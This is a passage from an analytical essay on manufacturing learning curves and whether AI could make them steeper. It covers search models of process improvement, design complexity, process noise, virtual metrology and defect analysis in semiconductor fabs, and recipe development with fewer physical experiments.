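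Full-scale conditions are harder to do without. Hatch and Mowery found that some knowledge was effectively lost when a process moved from development to manufacturing, because it applied only to the place where engineers had acquired it. Companies did better if they developed the process in a dedicated facility near the manufacturing fab, with the same equipment. But Appleyard and colleagues note that leading DRAM makers produce in such large volumes that no development fab can fully reproduce the conditions. This is one reason some of them moved new processes into manufacturing earlier, when they understood them less well. If even a real fab with identical tools can't fully reproduce production conditions, the claim that a simulation can do so needs strong evidence.

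Deliberate experiments produced learning at Bekaert, a large maker of steel wire, but they worked best on a real production line. Bekaert ran one line as a learning laboratory, and the number of improvement projects completed there explained the line's productivity curve. Three other lines tried to copy the approach, struggled, and relied on ordinary experience instead. Bekaert's factories also sometimes used results from small-scale laboratories at its central research facility. According to Bohn and Lapré, those results slowed the factories' learning on average, because the laboratories left out too much of the complexity of full-scale production.

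Companies also need enough production to pay for engineering. If a project costs $500,000 and saves $1 per unit, it breaks even at 500,000 units, so a company that expects to make 50,000 won't fund it. This could link output to learning even where all the learning comes from research. Sinclair and colleagues, whose study of chemical products is cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that cost followed production experience most closely for products that had their own research projects on the manufacturing process. They argue that experience raises expectations of future output, which increases the incentive to do the research.

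*Firm Strategies for Costly Engineering Learning*, an earlier theoretical paper, reaches a compatible result. Its models treat learning as a conscious decision by a firm that has to pay for engineering. The conditions that can make learning faster include fast-growing output and cheap engineering. If AI reduced the cost of the project above from $500,000 to $50,000, the project would break even at 50,000 units, and the smaller company would have a reason to do it.

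## Which parts of the improvement process AI would have to change

If much of a factory's learning comes from experiments, a theory of learning curves has to explain why experiments lower cost less and less as a product ages. One family of theories treats improvement as a search in which engineers try a change, keep it if it lowers cost and otherwise undo it. This makes it possible to work out which uses of AI would give a one-off gain and which would make the curve steeper.

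### Random search

The simplest version comes from Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*. A factory picks methods at random from a fixed population of possibilities and always uses the cheapest it has found so far. If the costs of those methods are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected cost after t trials is

c(t) = 1/(1 + t)

After 9 trials the expected cost is 0.1, and after 99 it is 0.01. In the long run, each doubling of trials halves the expected cost, a learning rate of 50%.

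McNerney and colleagues give an intuitive reason for this curve. If the current cost is c, a random proposal has a chance c of beating it, and a successful proposal halves it on average. The average saving per trial is therefore c × c/2. Half of all proposals succeed when the cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred does when it is 0.01, and that one saves very little. On average, the first thousand trials produce only seven or eight improvements, about three of them in the first ten trials.

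Muth's theory also fits real learning curves in that costs can fall slowly at first, improvements arrive irregularly, and cost reduction eventually stops. But its 50% learning rate is far above the usual rate, so something must make real products harder to improve than those in the theory.

### Parts that affect one another

In the model of Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (2000), interactions between production steps slow the search for improvements. McNerney and colleagues simplified that model enough to derive the learning-curve exponent.

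In their version, a design has n components, which can be parts of a product or steps in a process, and its cost is the sum of theirs. Changing one component also changes the cost of those that depend on it. In the basic case, each component affects d components, including itself. An attempt at improvement goes like this:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components whose costs depend on it.
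3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep all the new costs if their sum is lower than before. Otherwise, reject them all.

In a chip fab, a cheaper etching recipe might require a different film and a longer clean. Engineers would adopt it only if it lowered the total cost of the three steps.

The model also includes a parameter, γ, for how hard it is to improve a single component. The chance of drawing a cost below a low value c is proportional to c^γ. Halving a component's cost therefore halves the chance that the next draw will be lower if γ = 1, and quarters it if γ = 2.

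When d components change together, their new costs all have to be low at the same time. The chance of success is then proportional to c^(γd), so every halving of cost makes success 2^(γd) times rarer. The long-run result is

cost = constant × t^(-1/(γd))

| γd | Learning rate per doubling of attempts | Growth in total attempts needed to halve cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times |
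| 3 | 21% | 8 times |
| 4 | 16% | 16 times |
| 6 | 11% | 64 times |

A value of 3 gives roughly the 20% that Wright found for aircraft. The number of components does not affect the exponent, but a design with more components takes longer to get through its slow start.

Real components differ in how many others they affect. A component can become cheaper when engineers change it directly or when they change another component that affects it. How fast it improves depends on whichever of these changes involves the fewest components. The component for which this minimum is largest improves most slowly, so it comes to dominate the total cost and determines how fast the whole design improves. McNerney and colleagues call that component's minimum the design complexity, d*, and the exponent becomes 1/(γd*).

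In one simulated design with seven components, the slowest-improving component reduced the long-run learning rate from 29% to 16% when γ = 1. That component could improve only through changes that affected four components, while the next slowest needed changes to only two. It also made progress erratic, with long periods of no change and occasional large drops in cost.

### More attempts for each unit

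The t in these formulas counts attempts at improvement, not units made. McNerney and colleagues treat cumulative output as one possible proxy for attempts, along with investment, research spending and time. Output is a good proxy only while factories make roughly the same number of attempts per unit, and AI could easily change that number.

If a factory could try ten times as many changes on each unit, its learning per unit (k) would rise tenfold, a one-off gain.

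Screening by computer works the same way. A factory could generate 1,000 candidate recipes, predict the cost of each and physically test only the best. If the predictions were perfect, each physical test would be worth 1,000 random attempts, and the cost would fall to a tenth. But as long as the factory kept screening 1,000 candidates per test, the learning curve would have the same slope as before.

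The learning curve would steepen only if the number of attempts per unit kept growing with output. Growth in computing power could plausibly sustain that increase for a while if the predictions were good enough to replace physical attempts.

Even large increases in computing can yield only modest increases in discoveries. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI, assumes that some valid discoveries are easy to generate and a long tail of others is very rare. The cumulative computing needed to generate D discoveries then grows as D^α. If α is 2, finding twice as many takes four times the computing, so if computing doubles every year, discoveries double only every two years. Checking the discoveries takes additional resources. The diminishing returns follow from the assumed long tail, so the result is not evidence that factories face one.

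AI might also give engineers better options to search. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats applied research as a search through a given distribution of possibilities, and basic research as a way to shift that distribution. A new material or type of machine could produce such a shift for a factory. A single shift would bring a one-off gain. A steady stream of them would keep costs falling, but the pace would depend on basic research instead of the factory's output.

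### Fewer interactions between parts

By contrast, a single design change that reduces interactions can have a lasting effect on the exponent. If γd* falls from 3 to 2, the learning rate rises from about 21% to 29%. After ten doublings of attempts, the cost would be about 3% of its starting level instead of 10%.

AI could reduce interactions between process steps by compensating for the side effects of a change. Suppose an etching tool could adjust itself to whatever film thickness it received. Engineers could then alter the deposition step without retuning the etch, so one change would affect fewer steps. The benefit to the long-run learning rate would depend on which steps were simplified. Simplifying ten steps that already improve quickly would not change d* if the slowest-improving step still interacted with as many others as before.

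Physics also limits how far engineers can separate the parts of a design. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, discuss work by Daniel Whitney that compares chips with machines that handle a lot of power. Chip designers can electrically isolate one part of a circuit from another because the signals carry very little power. Designers of high-power machines have to match the parts closely to transfer power efficiently, and they spend much of their effort on unwanted side effects. (This is about the design of the circuit. Making the chip is another matter, since each processing step acts on whatever the earlier ones left on the wafer.)

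The other part of the exponent is γ. McNerney and colleagues say that it depends partly on how good inventors are at generating improvements, so AI might lower it. But an AI system that proposed good options ten times as often, at every level of cost, would leave γ unchanged. The effect would be the same as making ten times as many attempts, which is again a one-off gain. AI would lower γ only if its advantage over random proposals grew as the cost fell.

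### A constant chance of success

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than random search. In the most favourable case, the designer's chance of success would never fall at all, however good the product became. If each trial has a constant chance s of success, and a success removes a fraction r of the remaining cost, then on average

dc/dt = −s × r × c

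and therefore

c(t) = c(0) × e^(−s × r × t)

The cost now falls exponentially with the number of trials. In random search, it follows a power law instead, because the factor s shrinks as the cost falls.

The table compares the two searches for γd* = 3. Both start with a 20% chance of success, and each success removes a quarter of the remaining cost, the average for random search at this value of γd*. The figures use the average saving for each trial.

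| Trials | Cost, random search | Chance that the next random trial succeeds | Cost, constant 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| 10 | 73 | 8% | 60 |
| 100 | 39 | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 0.13% | practically 0 |

If every trial has the same chance of success, the learning rate rises with each doubling, because each doubling contains more trials than the last. Going from 10 trials to 20 cuts the cost by 40%, and going from 20 to 40 cuts it by 64%. If the factory ran a constant number of trials per unit, its learning rate would soon exceed any historical norm.

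Linz and Zabinsky (2022), in *Hesitant Adaptive Search with Estimation and Quantile Adaptive Search for Global Optimization*, describe a formal version of this search. On each trial, the searcher either lands at random somewhere in the region that beats the current best, or stays put. If the chance of landing in the better region is always at least s, and measurements are exact, the expected number of trials is at most about

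1 + (1/s) × ln(size of the whole space ÷ size of the target region)

If one recipe in a million meets the target, blind search needs about a million trials on average, while guided search with s = 20% needs about 70. If only one in a billion meets the target, guided search needs about 105.

Linz and Zabinsky present the method as a tool for analysis and say that running it directly would be impractical. To pick a point from the better region, the searcher has to know where it is. A predictive model would have to provide that information.

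#### What the predictive model would have to do

Choosing which proposals to adopt gets harder as the product improves, because fewer of them would lower cost. Suppose a model approves 90% of the proposals that would lower cost and 1% of those that wouldn't. If one proposal in ten would lower cost, about 91% of the approved proposals succeed. The success rate falls to 48% if one in a hundred would, 8% if one in a thousand would, and below 1% if one in ten thousand would.

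Once improvements are rare, this model raises the chance of success by a factor of about 90 at most. So even a very good model gives only a one-off gain if its error rate is fixed. To keep the chance of success constant, the share of bad proposals that it approves would have to fall as fast as improvements became rarer. With γd* = 3, that share would have to fall eightfold every time the cost halved. The model would also have to do this among recipes better than any the factory has used, where it has the least data. Whether real algorithms and simulators can stay accurate enough near a target is an empirical question.

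*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) builds the decline into its economic model. A predictive model ranks candidates by their chance of success, and researchers test them from the top down until one works or the next is not worth the cost of testing. Better predictions raise the chances of candidates near the top of the list and lower those of most of the rest.

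For example, suppose the first three candidates have chances of 30%, 20% and 10%. Researchers who test up to three, stopping at the first success, have a 50% chance of finding one and run 2.3 tests on average. If a better model finds candidates with chances of 60%, 10% and 5%, they have a 66% chance of success and run only 1.8 tests. But the chances now fall more steeply from one candidate to the next. To keep them high, the researchers would have to use each result to improve the model. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that better predictions may achieve little without investment in testing capacity, which becomes the bottleneck.

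#### Small steps and noise

On a smooth enough problem, a much simpler method can keep the chance of success roughly constant. It makes random changes close to the current best, taking bigger steps after frequent successes and smaller ones after frequent failures. A common target is one success in five trials, as described in *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013). A companion paper, *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013), proves that the distance to the optimum then shrinks exponentially for a class of problems that look the same at every scale, such as a smooth bowl.

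This weakens the idea that only advanced AI could escape the power law. It also raises the question of why factories don't already have exponential learning curves, since their engineers have always adjusted existing recipes. One reason may be that the steps interact, which makes the problem far less smooth than a bowl. Another may be process noise, uncontrolled variation that hides the effect of a deliberate change.

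As the steps get smaller, so do the gains from each success, while the noise stays the same. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many measurements. If each halving of the cost takes a fixed number of trials, as it would with a constant chance of success, then each halving needs about four times as many measurements as the one before. The cost therefore falls in inverse proportion to the square root of total measurements. Noise alone would thus turn the exponential curve back into a power law, with a learning rate of 29% per doubling of measurements.

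Halving the noise would cut the necessary measurements to a quarter, another one-off gain. In Linz and Zabinsky's analysis, the upper limit on the number of evaluations rises, under certain conditions, in proportion to the number of settings when measurements are exact, but with the cube of that number when they are noisy. They suggest putting effort into trying new points during the search rather than measuring each one very precisely.

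### How far to trust the search models

Random search poorly describes what engineers do. They understand some of the physics, remember what failed last time and rarely propose a change without a reason to think it will help. The power law could still hold if their knowledge mostly multiplied the value of each attempt by a constant, but it could also have a cause other than random search.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives similar curves from how often a learner encounters different situations. Suppose each batch reveals one of 100 equally common faults, and engineers permanently fix every fault they see. The chance that the next batch shows a new fault falls exponentially, to 37% after 100 batches, 13% after 200 and under 1% after 500. If the fault frequencies instead follow a power law, with a few common faults and many rare ones, the learning curve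 also follows a power law.

In this kind of learning, if AI helped engineers fix every fault they saw, when they used to fix only one in ten, the effect would be about the same as running ten times as many batches. The exponent would not change, because it depends on how often the faults occur. To change it, the factory would need to encounter rare faults more often than they occur in production, perhaps in simulation. Novikov warns that different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so a factory can't determine from its learning curve alone which of these models applies to it.

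Search models also predict the same improvement for everyone who makes the same number of attempts. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) builds on Muth's and McNerney's models, which it credits with explaining why repeated attempts improve along a power law. But it finds two groups whose paths diverge, which those models cannot explain. The models may also fail to explain why some chip fabs learn faster than others from the same production volume.

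#### Floors and bottlenecks

In the models, costs can fall towards zero, but real products need materials, energy and machine time. Suppose $20 of a product's initial $100 cost is for materials that no process change can save. In the earlier comparison, 100 trials of guided search, with a constant chance of success, would bring the cost down to about $20.50, while random search would reach about $52. Guided search could then save only about another 50 cents, so the learning rate would be very high for a few doublings and then drop to almost zero.

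Even an ideal search would amount to a one-off gain in the long run if it worked on a single process with a fixed limit. Chip yields, for example, cannot exceed 100%. A fab with this kind of AI would reach mature yield sooner, but it could repeat the gain only when it introduced a new process with more to learn.

Bottlenecks can appear well before a product reaches its physical limits. *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2023) examines the cost of solar power systems. Hardware improved rapidly, and the gains spread through global trade. Soft technology, which includes the work of installing systems and getting permits, improved more slowly and did not spread between countries as readily, so soft costs became a larger share of the total. An AI system that made better solar cells would do little to reduce these soft costs.

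#### Evidence on design complexity

The model predicts that technologies with more interactions have lower learning rates. Checking this directly requires a map of the dependencies in each design. Basnet and Magee found only one such map for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew, so they used patents instead.

One study counted six words that often signal unwanted interactions, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", in about 100 highly cited patents for each of 27 technologies. The technologies' performance had improved at rates ranging from 3% to 65% a year, and those with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the count accounted for about 31% of the variation. In 20 random groups of 14 technologies, the correlation was always positive, ranging from 0.41 to 0.81.

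This is encouraging for the theory, but the measure of interactions is crude. Medical CT and MRI scanners ranked among the technologies with the fewest interactions, which is hard to believe of the machines themselves. The study also measured improvement per year, not per doubling of output or attempts, so a technology could appear to improve faster simply because more people were working on it.

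Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and argue that design complexity and how much each installation needs customizing help explain why the rates differ. They say researchers still lack a consistent way to measure either feature. According to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, highly complex technologies improve slowly because they are extremely difficult to simulate or test in a laboratory. If that is right, the products that could gain the most from cheap simulated trials may be the hardest to simulate well.

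## Measuring and controlling the process with machine learning

Much of the machine learning in chip fabs keeps existing recipes on target instead of searching for new ones. It predicts what a tool has done to each wafer, so a controller can correct the tool as it drifts. Tighter control means fewer faulty chips. It could also help a fab learn faster, because a steadier process lets engineers detect a real improvement with fewer wafers.

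### The control loop

Suppose a deposition tool should coat every wafer with a film 100 nanometres (nm) thick. Film also builds up inside the chamber and changes how much gas the chamber consumes, so the thickness drifts until technicians clean the tool. Fabs manage this with a loop:

1. Sensors in the tool record pressure, temperature, gas flow and electric current, often once a second or faster. Engineers call these records traces.
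2. Fault-detection software compares the traces with normal limits and raises an alarm if something is clearly wrong.
3. A metrology tool measures the film on a sample of the wafers.
4. A virtual metrology model, which has learned from wafers with both traces and measurements, predicts the thickness on the others.
5. A run-to-run controller compares the measured or predicted thickness with the target and adjusts the recipe for the next wafer.
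6. If a new measurement differs too much from the prediction, engineers or software update the model.

Fabs used run-to-run control long before modern AI. Machine learning mainly improves the predictions in step 4, which the controller uses when there is no measurement.

The loop is harder to run in a fab that makes many products, because a chip's layout also affects the thickness of the film. In a conference presentation, Choi, Jayaram and colleagues (2024) at the software company Siemens EDA described a model trained on data from 70 products and 15 chambers. Its predictions improved when they added features of each chip's layout. Their controller also reduced variation between chambers and between products, but only in a simulation of one generation of chips.

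### Eight wafers of drift

A common controller uses an exponentially weighted moving average, in which recent errors count for more than old ones. It keeps an estimate, a, of how far the tool is off:

new a = old a + λ × (thickness − target)

It then changes the tool's thickness setting to target − a. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly the controller reacts to each result.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and a tool's film gets 1 nm thinner with every wafer. The first film is 99 nm thick, so the controller changes a from 0 to −0.5 and sets the requested thickness to 100.5 nm. The tool now deposits 2 nm less than requested, so the second film is 98.5 nm thick instead of the 98 nm it would have been without the correction.

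The table shows how far each film falls below the target, in nm. In the two middle columns, the fab measures only wafers 4 and 8. The virtual metrology predictions are alternately 0.4 nm too high and 0.4 nm too low.

| Wafer | No control | Every fourth wafer measured | Same measurements, with predictions in between | Every wafer measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
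| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The imperfect predictions work almost as well as measuring every wafer. With sampled measurements alone, the error keeps growing until it cycles between 5 and 8 nm. Raising λ to 1 would reduce that to between 1 and 4 nm, but the controller would then pass any measurement error straight into the recipe. (Even with every wafer measured, the film stays 2 nm too thin, because this controller always lags behind a steady drift. More elaborate ones estimate the drift as well.)

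Random prediction errors largely cancel out, but a constant error does not. If the model always predicted 1 nm too much, the controller would leave the films about a further 1 nm thinner. If the model missed the drift and predicted 100 nm every time, the controller would do nothing until the next physical measurement. A useful model therefore has to stay accurate as the tool changes.

### How well the models predict

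Building a separate model for every process takes a lot of engineering time. In *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?*, Li, Hsieh and Cheng (2026) tested whether one general model, TabPFN-3.5, could replace them. TabPFN-3.5 works on tables of numbers and was trained on many artificial datasets. Engineers give it the traces and measurements from some reference wafers, and it predicts the measurement for a new trace without retraining.

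The test covered 3,622 production wafers from six processes: one etching, one deposition and four diffusion, which uses heat to spread atoms through a material. TabPFN-3.5 had a lower average error than eight other models on all six. Its error ranged from 35% to 69% of the standard deviation of the measurements. If the measurements followed a bell curve, always guessing the average would give an error of about 80%, so the model was much better than guessing at its best and only slightly better at its worst. On the etching process, its lead over XGBoost, an established method, was negligible (an error of 13.36 against 13.39).

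TabPFN-3.5 took up to 5.4 seconds to predict the result for one wafer, while the other models took at most a tenth of a second. This delay is probably tolerable for a single tool, since the process steps took several minutes, but the computing time could add up across a whole fab.

A shortage of measurements is a bigger problem, because virtual metrology reduces the need for measurements but still depends on them. On one diffusion process, the median error was 0.76 with 30 reference wafers and 0.32 with 393. On another, the error with 30 wafers ranged from 0.43 to 0.79, depending on which 30 were used.

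Li and colleagues did not test the model on wafers in production order, so the model could learn from wafers made after the ones it had to predict. This matters because the relation between traces and results can change suddenly. They cite an earlier case in which the existing model's average error rose from 10.03 to 44.34 after an etching line began making a new product with the same recipe.

#### Adapting to drift

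Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), a team that includes engineers from Samsung, tested models under drift in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*. They used two sets of etching data, with 899 and 5,798 wafers, training each model on the earliest quarter of the wafers and keeping the latest 60% for a final test. Their own method, GRAPE, starts with a fixed linear model. It then corrects the predictions by changing the weight of some sensor features and by keeping a moving average of recent errors for each tool and chamber.

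Each model's score is its R², the share of the variation in the measurements that its predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, and one that only matches guessing the average scores 0. In the final test, an ordinary linear model without updates scored about −0.6 on both datasets, much worse than guessing the average. GRAPE scored 0.96 on the smaller dataset and 0.21 on the larger one.

GRAPE's score of 0.96 is not strong evidence that it can predict small differences between wafers. In an earlier test period on the same process, it scored only 0.19, although its typical error was smaller then. The measurements varied over five times as much in the later period, so a model could score well by following only the large shifts. Most of GRAPE's success also came from the moving averages, without which its scores in the final test fell to −0.44 and −0.59.

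GRAPE also received the true measurement immediately after each prediction. In a fab that measures few wafers, or waits hours for the results, corrections would arrive later and the model's predictions would stay wrong for longer.

#### Correlation and cause

More elaborate models don't always predict much better than simple ones. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Han, Lee and Ko, 2026) predicted film thickness on 804 production wafers from Intel. Its model weights each sensor at each process step and uses the weighted signals to predict the thickness of each film layer. It scored an R² of 0.723, against 0.711 for a simple neural network. With only 126 wafers in the test set, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

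Han and colleagues say the weights could help engineers find the causes of variation. The high weights on temperature and on the first and last steps, when the chamber heats up or cools down, are physically plausible. But a high weight shows only that a signal helps with prediction. For example, if a worn valve disturbs both the pressure and the film, the pump may work harder to compensate. Pump power would then predict film thickness very well, but adjusting the pump would not repair the valve. Han and colleagues leave checking the weights against physics and chemistry to future work.

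Some variation may not show up in the model's inputs. Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues (2026), in *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain*, studied about 14 production runs of a light-sensing device. Roughly half of the variation in the device's gain, or amplification, was between runs and half was within them. The recipe stayed the same within each run, so no model given only the recipe could explain the within-run variation. A wafer's place in the run also affected its gain, but the direction of the effect differed from run to run, so a single model for all the runs averaged most of it away.

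### From better control to better yield

In December 2022, the Korean memory maker SK hynix began using virtual metrology software on thin-film deposition in its production fabs. The software, Panoptes VM, comes from Gauss Labs, a start-up in which SK hynix has invested. SK hynix (2023) reported that process variability fell by an average of 21.5% after engineers linked the software's predictions to the process controller. SK hynix (2024) put the improvement at 29%. By then, the software had made predictions for more than 50 million wafers.

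These figures are better evidence of practical value than a prediction score because they describe what happened to the product. However, the company defines variability only loosely, as fluctuation in product quality, and does not say which statistic the percentages refer to or describe a comparison group. It also says that yield rose but gives no figure, and neither does Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0*, which repeats the claim.

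The effect on yield depends on how much variation the chip can tolerate. Suppose film thickness follows a bell curve centred on the target, with a standard deviation of 1 nm, and any film more than 2 nm off target ruins the chip. About 4.6% of chips would then fail. Reducing the standard deviation by 29% would cut failures to 0.5%, raising yield by about four percentage points. If the chip could tolerate an error of 3 nm, only 0.27% would fail before the reduction, so the same reduction would raise yield by only about a quarter of a point.

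Gauss Labs has also tried to ease the shortage of measurements. Its newer models pool data from chambers that behave alike. Another program removes noise from the electron-microscope images that engineers use to measure tiny features. In tests with SK hynix, it cut imaging time by up to three-quarters. The company expects this to raise the productivity of the measuring equipment by 42%. Unlike virtual metrology, faster imaging would give the fab more real measurements, which could improve the predictions.

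### Classifying defects and finding their causes

Control keeps a working process near its target, but it does little about scratches, stray particles or a failing part. Fabs look for these with inspection tools that scan the wafer and flag suspicious spots for an electron microscope. Software then sorts the images by defect type. To find the cause, engineers compare the images with alarm logs, sensor data and the wafer's history. *SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) reports that the whole analysis can take days or weeks.

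SemiFA uses AI to draft the analysis. An image model classifies the defect, and a language model combines the result with equipment data and similar past cases to suggest causes and recipe changes. It produced a report in 48 seconds and classified 92.1% of 140 test images correctly. But a program had drawn about a third of the images in the dataset, including every scratch, stray particle and edge crack, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the drawings. A language model also wrote the example reports, and another scored the suggested causes. The experiment shows that AI can quickly write a plausible report, which is much easier than finding the true cause.

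Hu, Marandi and Modarres (2026), in *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, report a comparison with conventional control charts and fault detection in chip manufacturing. Their system combines rules written by experts with a language model that reads logs and notes. It reduced the average time to detect a fault from 7.4 hours to 1.2. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms, rose from 0.59 to 0.83, and the time engineers spent assessing each event fell from 72 minutes to 18. (One of the three works at DML Inc., which shares its name with the method.)

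Detecting faults earlier can save many wafers. If a faulty tool processes 20 wafers an hour, finding the fault after 7.4 hours exposes 148 wafers, compared with 24 after 1.2 hours. Faster diagnosis also helps engineers learn, but less than the reported time savings suggest, because they still have to test the fix. If analysis takes two weeks and testing a fix takes eight, even instant analysis would raise the number of cycles from 5.2 to 6.5 a year, a gain of 25%.

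Large chipmakers have begun using similar tools. Samsung has introduced its own "Defect Agent", which analyses images of particles and defects on the wafer and proposes causes and remedies, according to 이정완 (2026), in *삼성전자, 반도체 미세결함 검사에 자체개발 AI 도입*. Intel used AI agents for eight months to monitor important fab equipment. The agents found signs of trouble 30% faster and saved about $7.5 million a year in a single case, according to 이형두 (2026), in *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*. One case can't show how much such agents reduce the overall cost of a chip.

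### Why less noise means faster learning

Bohn examined how often process noise would mislead engineers who test a new recipe by splitting a batch of wafers between it and the old one. Bohn simulated thousands of these experiments using wafer-by-wafer yields from normal production at five fabs, each time drawing two groups of up to 12 wafers from the same batch. Both groups had gone through the same process, so any difference between them was noise.

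The chance of overlooking a 3% improvement in yield exceeded 20% in all but one fab and reached about 40% in the noisiest. For a 1% improvement, the chance was 37% to 47% across the fabs, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Most improvements after a product's first year were this small, adding between 0.5% and 3%, but Bohn estimated that one percentage point of yield on a single product could be worth $250,000 to $2.5 million a year.

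#### How many wafers an experiment needs

Suppose each recipe gets n wafers, the yield of individual wafers has a standard deviation of σ, and the new recipe's true advantage is δ. The difference between the two averages then varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ × √(2/n). For the better recipe to come out ahead 90% of the time, δ has to be 1.28 times as large as this, which gives

n = 3.3 × (σ ÷ δ)²

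If the standard deviation, σ, is 20% and the new recipe raises yield by 3%, engineers need about 146 wafers for each recipe to detect the improvement. If better control halves σ to 10%, they need only 37, because the number of wafers needed is proportional to the variance, σ².

Something close to this happened in one of Bohn's fabs. Over two years, its noise, measured as the standard deviation of the logarithm of yield, fell from 0.196 to 0.094. The number of batches needed for a 90% chance of detecting a 1% improvement fell from 148 to 41, or from about seven weeks of production to two at 20 batches a week. The noisiest fab would have needed 630 batches for the same chance.

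If all of a fab's learning came from experiments like these, halving the noise would let it learn four times as much from each unit. With a learning rate of 20%, cost would eventually be 36% lower at any given output, the same saving as two extra doublings of production. The real gain would be smaller, because engineers also need time to think of changes worth testing.

#### What virtual metrology could contribute

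If SK hynix's 29% reduction refers to the standard deviation, the variance fell by about half. An experiment on that deposition step would then need about half as many wafers if engineers judged it by film thickness. An experiment judged by final yield would benefit far less, because hundreds of other steps also add variation. If deposition accounted for 5% of the variance in yield, halving its contribution would reduce the number of wafers by only 2.5%. To run yield experiments with far fewer wafers, a fab would have to improve control at many of the steps that affect yield.

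Predictions can also reduce noise in the analysis of experiments, even if nobody uses them to control the tool. Engineers can subtract the predicted thickness from the measured one and compare what remains. If the model explains a share R² of the variation, the experiment needs only 1 − R² times as many wafers. An experiment that used to need 100 wafers would need 28 with the Intel study's R² of 0.72, and 79 with GRAPE's 0.21.

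This works only if the change under test does not alter the signals the model uses. If engineers increase the gas flow and the model predicts a thicker film because of it, subtracting the prediction will remove the effect they want to measure. A run-to-run controller can also cancel a deliberate change by treating it as drift. Engineers therefore have to apply the same corrections to both groups of wafers.

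Predictions for every wafer also make it easier to learn from ordinary production. SK hynix (2026) reported that Panoptes VM revealed differences between tools that had been hard to analyse because the fab measured so few wafers. Engineers can use such differences to decide where to look for a fault. But millions of predictions provide less information than millions of measurements would, because they all depend on the same limited set of measured wafers and share its gaps.

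Some noise comes from mistakes. One person told Bohn that up to a third of special batches might be processed incorrectly at some point. Software that loads the right recipe for each experimental wafer could prevent many of these errors without sophisticated AI.

### How far noise reduction can go

Even a perfectly steady process would produce some noise, because chance determines which chips the remaining defects hit. On a wafer with 600 chips and an average yield of 80%, this alone gives yield a standard deviation of about 2% of its average. Clustered defects would make it larger. The quietest fabs in Bohn's study had noise of about 10%, so they had plenty of room to reduce it, though not to zero.

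Reducing noise would make the learning curve steeper only if the noise kept falling. To raise the learning rate from 20% to 30%, the standard deviation would have to fall by about 19% with every doubling of output. A fab that started with a standard deviation of 10% would reach the 2% floor in fewer than eight doublings, even if every other source of noise could be removed.

In practice, noise does not fall so steadily. In another of Bohn's fabs, it fell by about a third in six months, then rose, and took another 18 months to return to roughly the same low. Bohn also expected the best improvements to come first, leaving engineers to look for smaller and smaller effects. If those effects shrank as fast as the noise, an experiment would need as many wafers as before.

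Process control might still make the learning curve steeper by reducing the interactions between steps. For example, virtual metrology could supply the film thickness to an etching tool that adjusts itself. A fab could test this by counting how many other steps engineers have to retune after each change, before and after it installs such a system. A fall in that number at the slowest-improving steps would be much stronger evidence of a steeper curve than a more accurate prediction of film thickness.

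## Finding process recipes with fewer physical experiments

A controller can only hold a process at a recipe that someone has already found. To develop a new etching or deposition step, engineers run trial recipes on wafers, measure the results and adjust the settings until the process meets its specification. The money they spend on these experiments is called the cost-to-target. AI could reduce this cost by choosing better trials, but the learning curve would become steeper only if the saving kept growing as recipes became harder to find.

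### Lam's etching game

Lam Research, a large American maker of etching and deposition tools, measured the saving with a game. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers and algorithms competed to develop a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in a silicon dioxide film. The etching was simulated, so all the players faced the same process.

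A recipe had 11 settings: pressure, wafer temperature, two power levels, five gas flows, and the length and frequency of the power pulses. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) lists the six targets that a recipe had to meet at once. For example, the hole had to be 190 to 210 nm across at the top and at its widest point, and at least 350 nm of the protective mask had to survive.

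Lam charged each player $1,000 per recipe and $1,000 per batch, based on its actual costs. Four recipes cost $5,000 if submitted together and $8,000 if submitted one at a time. A random recipe had about a 0.003% chance of meeting the targets, so finding one by random search would take about 33,000 recipes on average.

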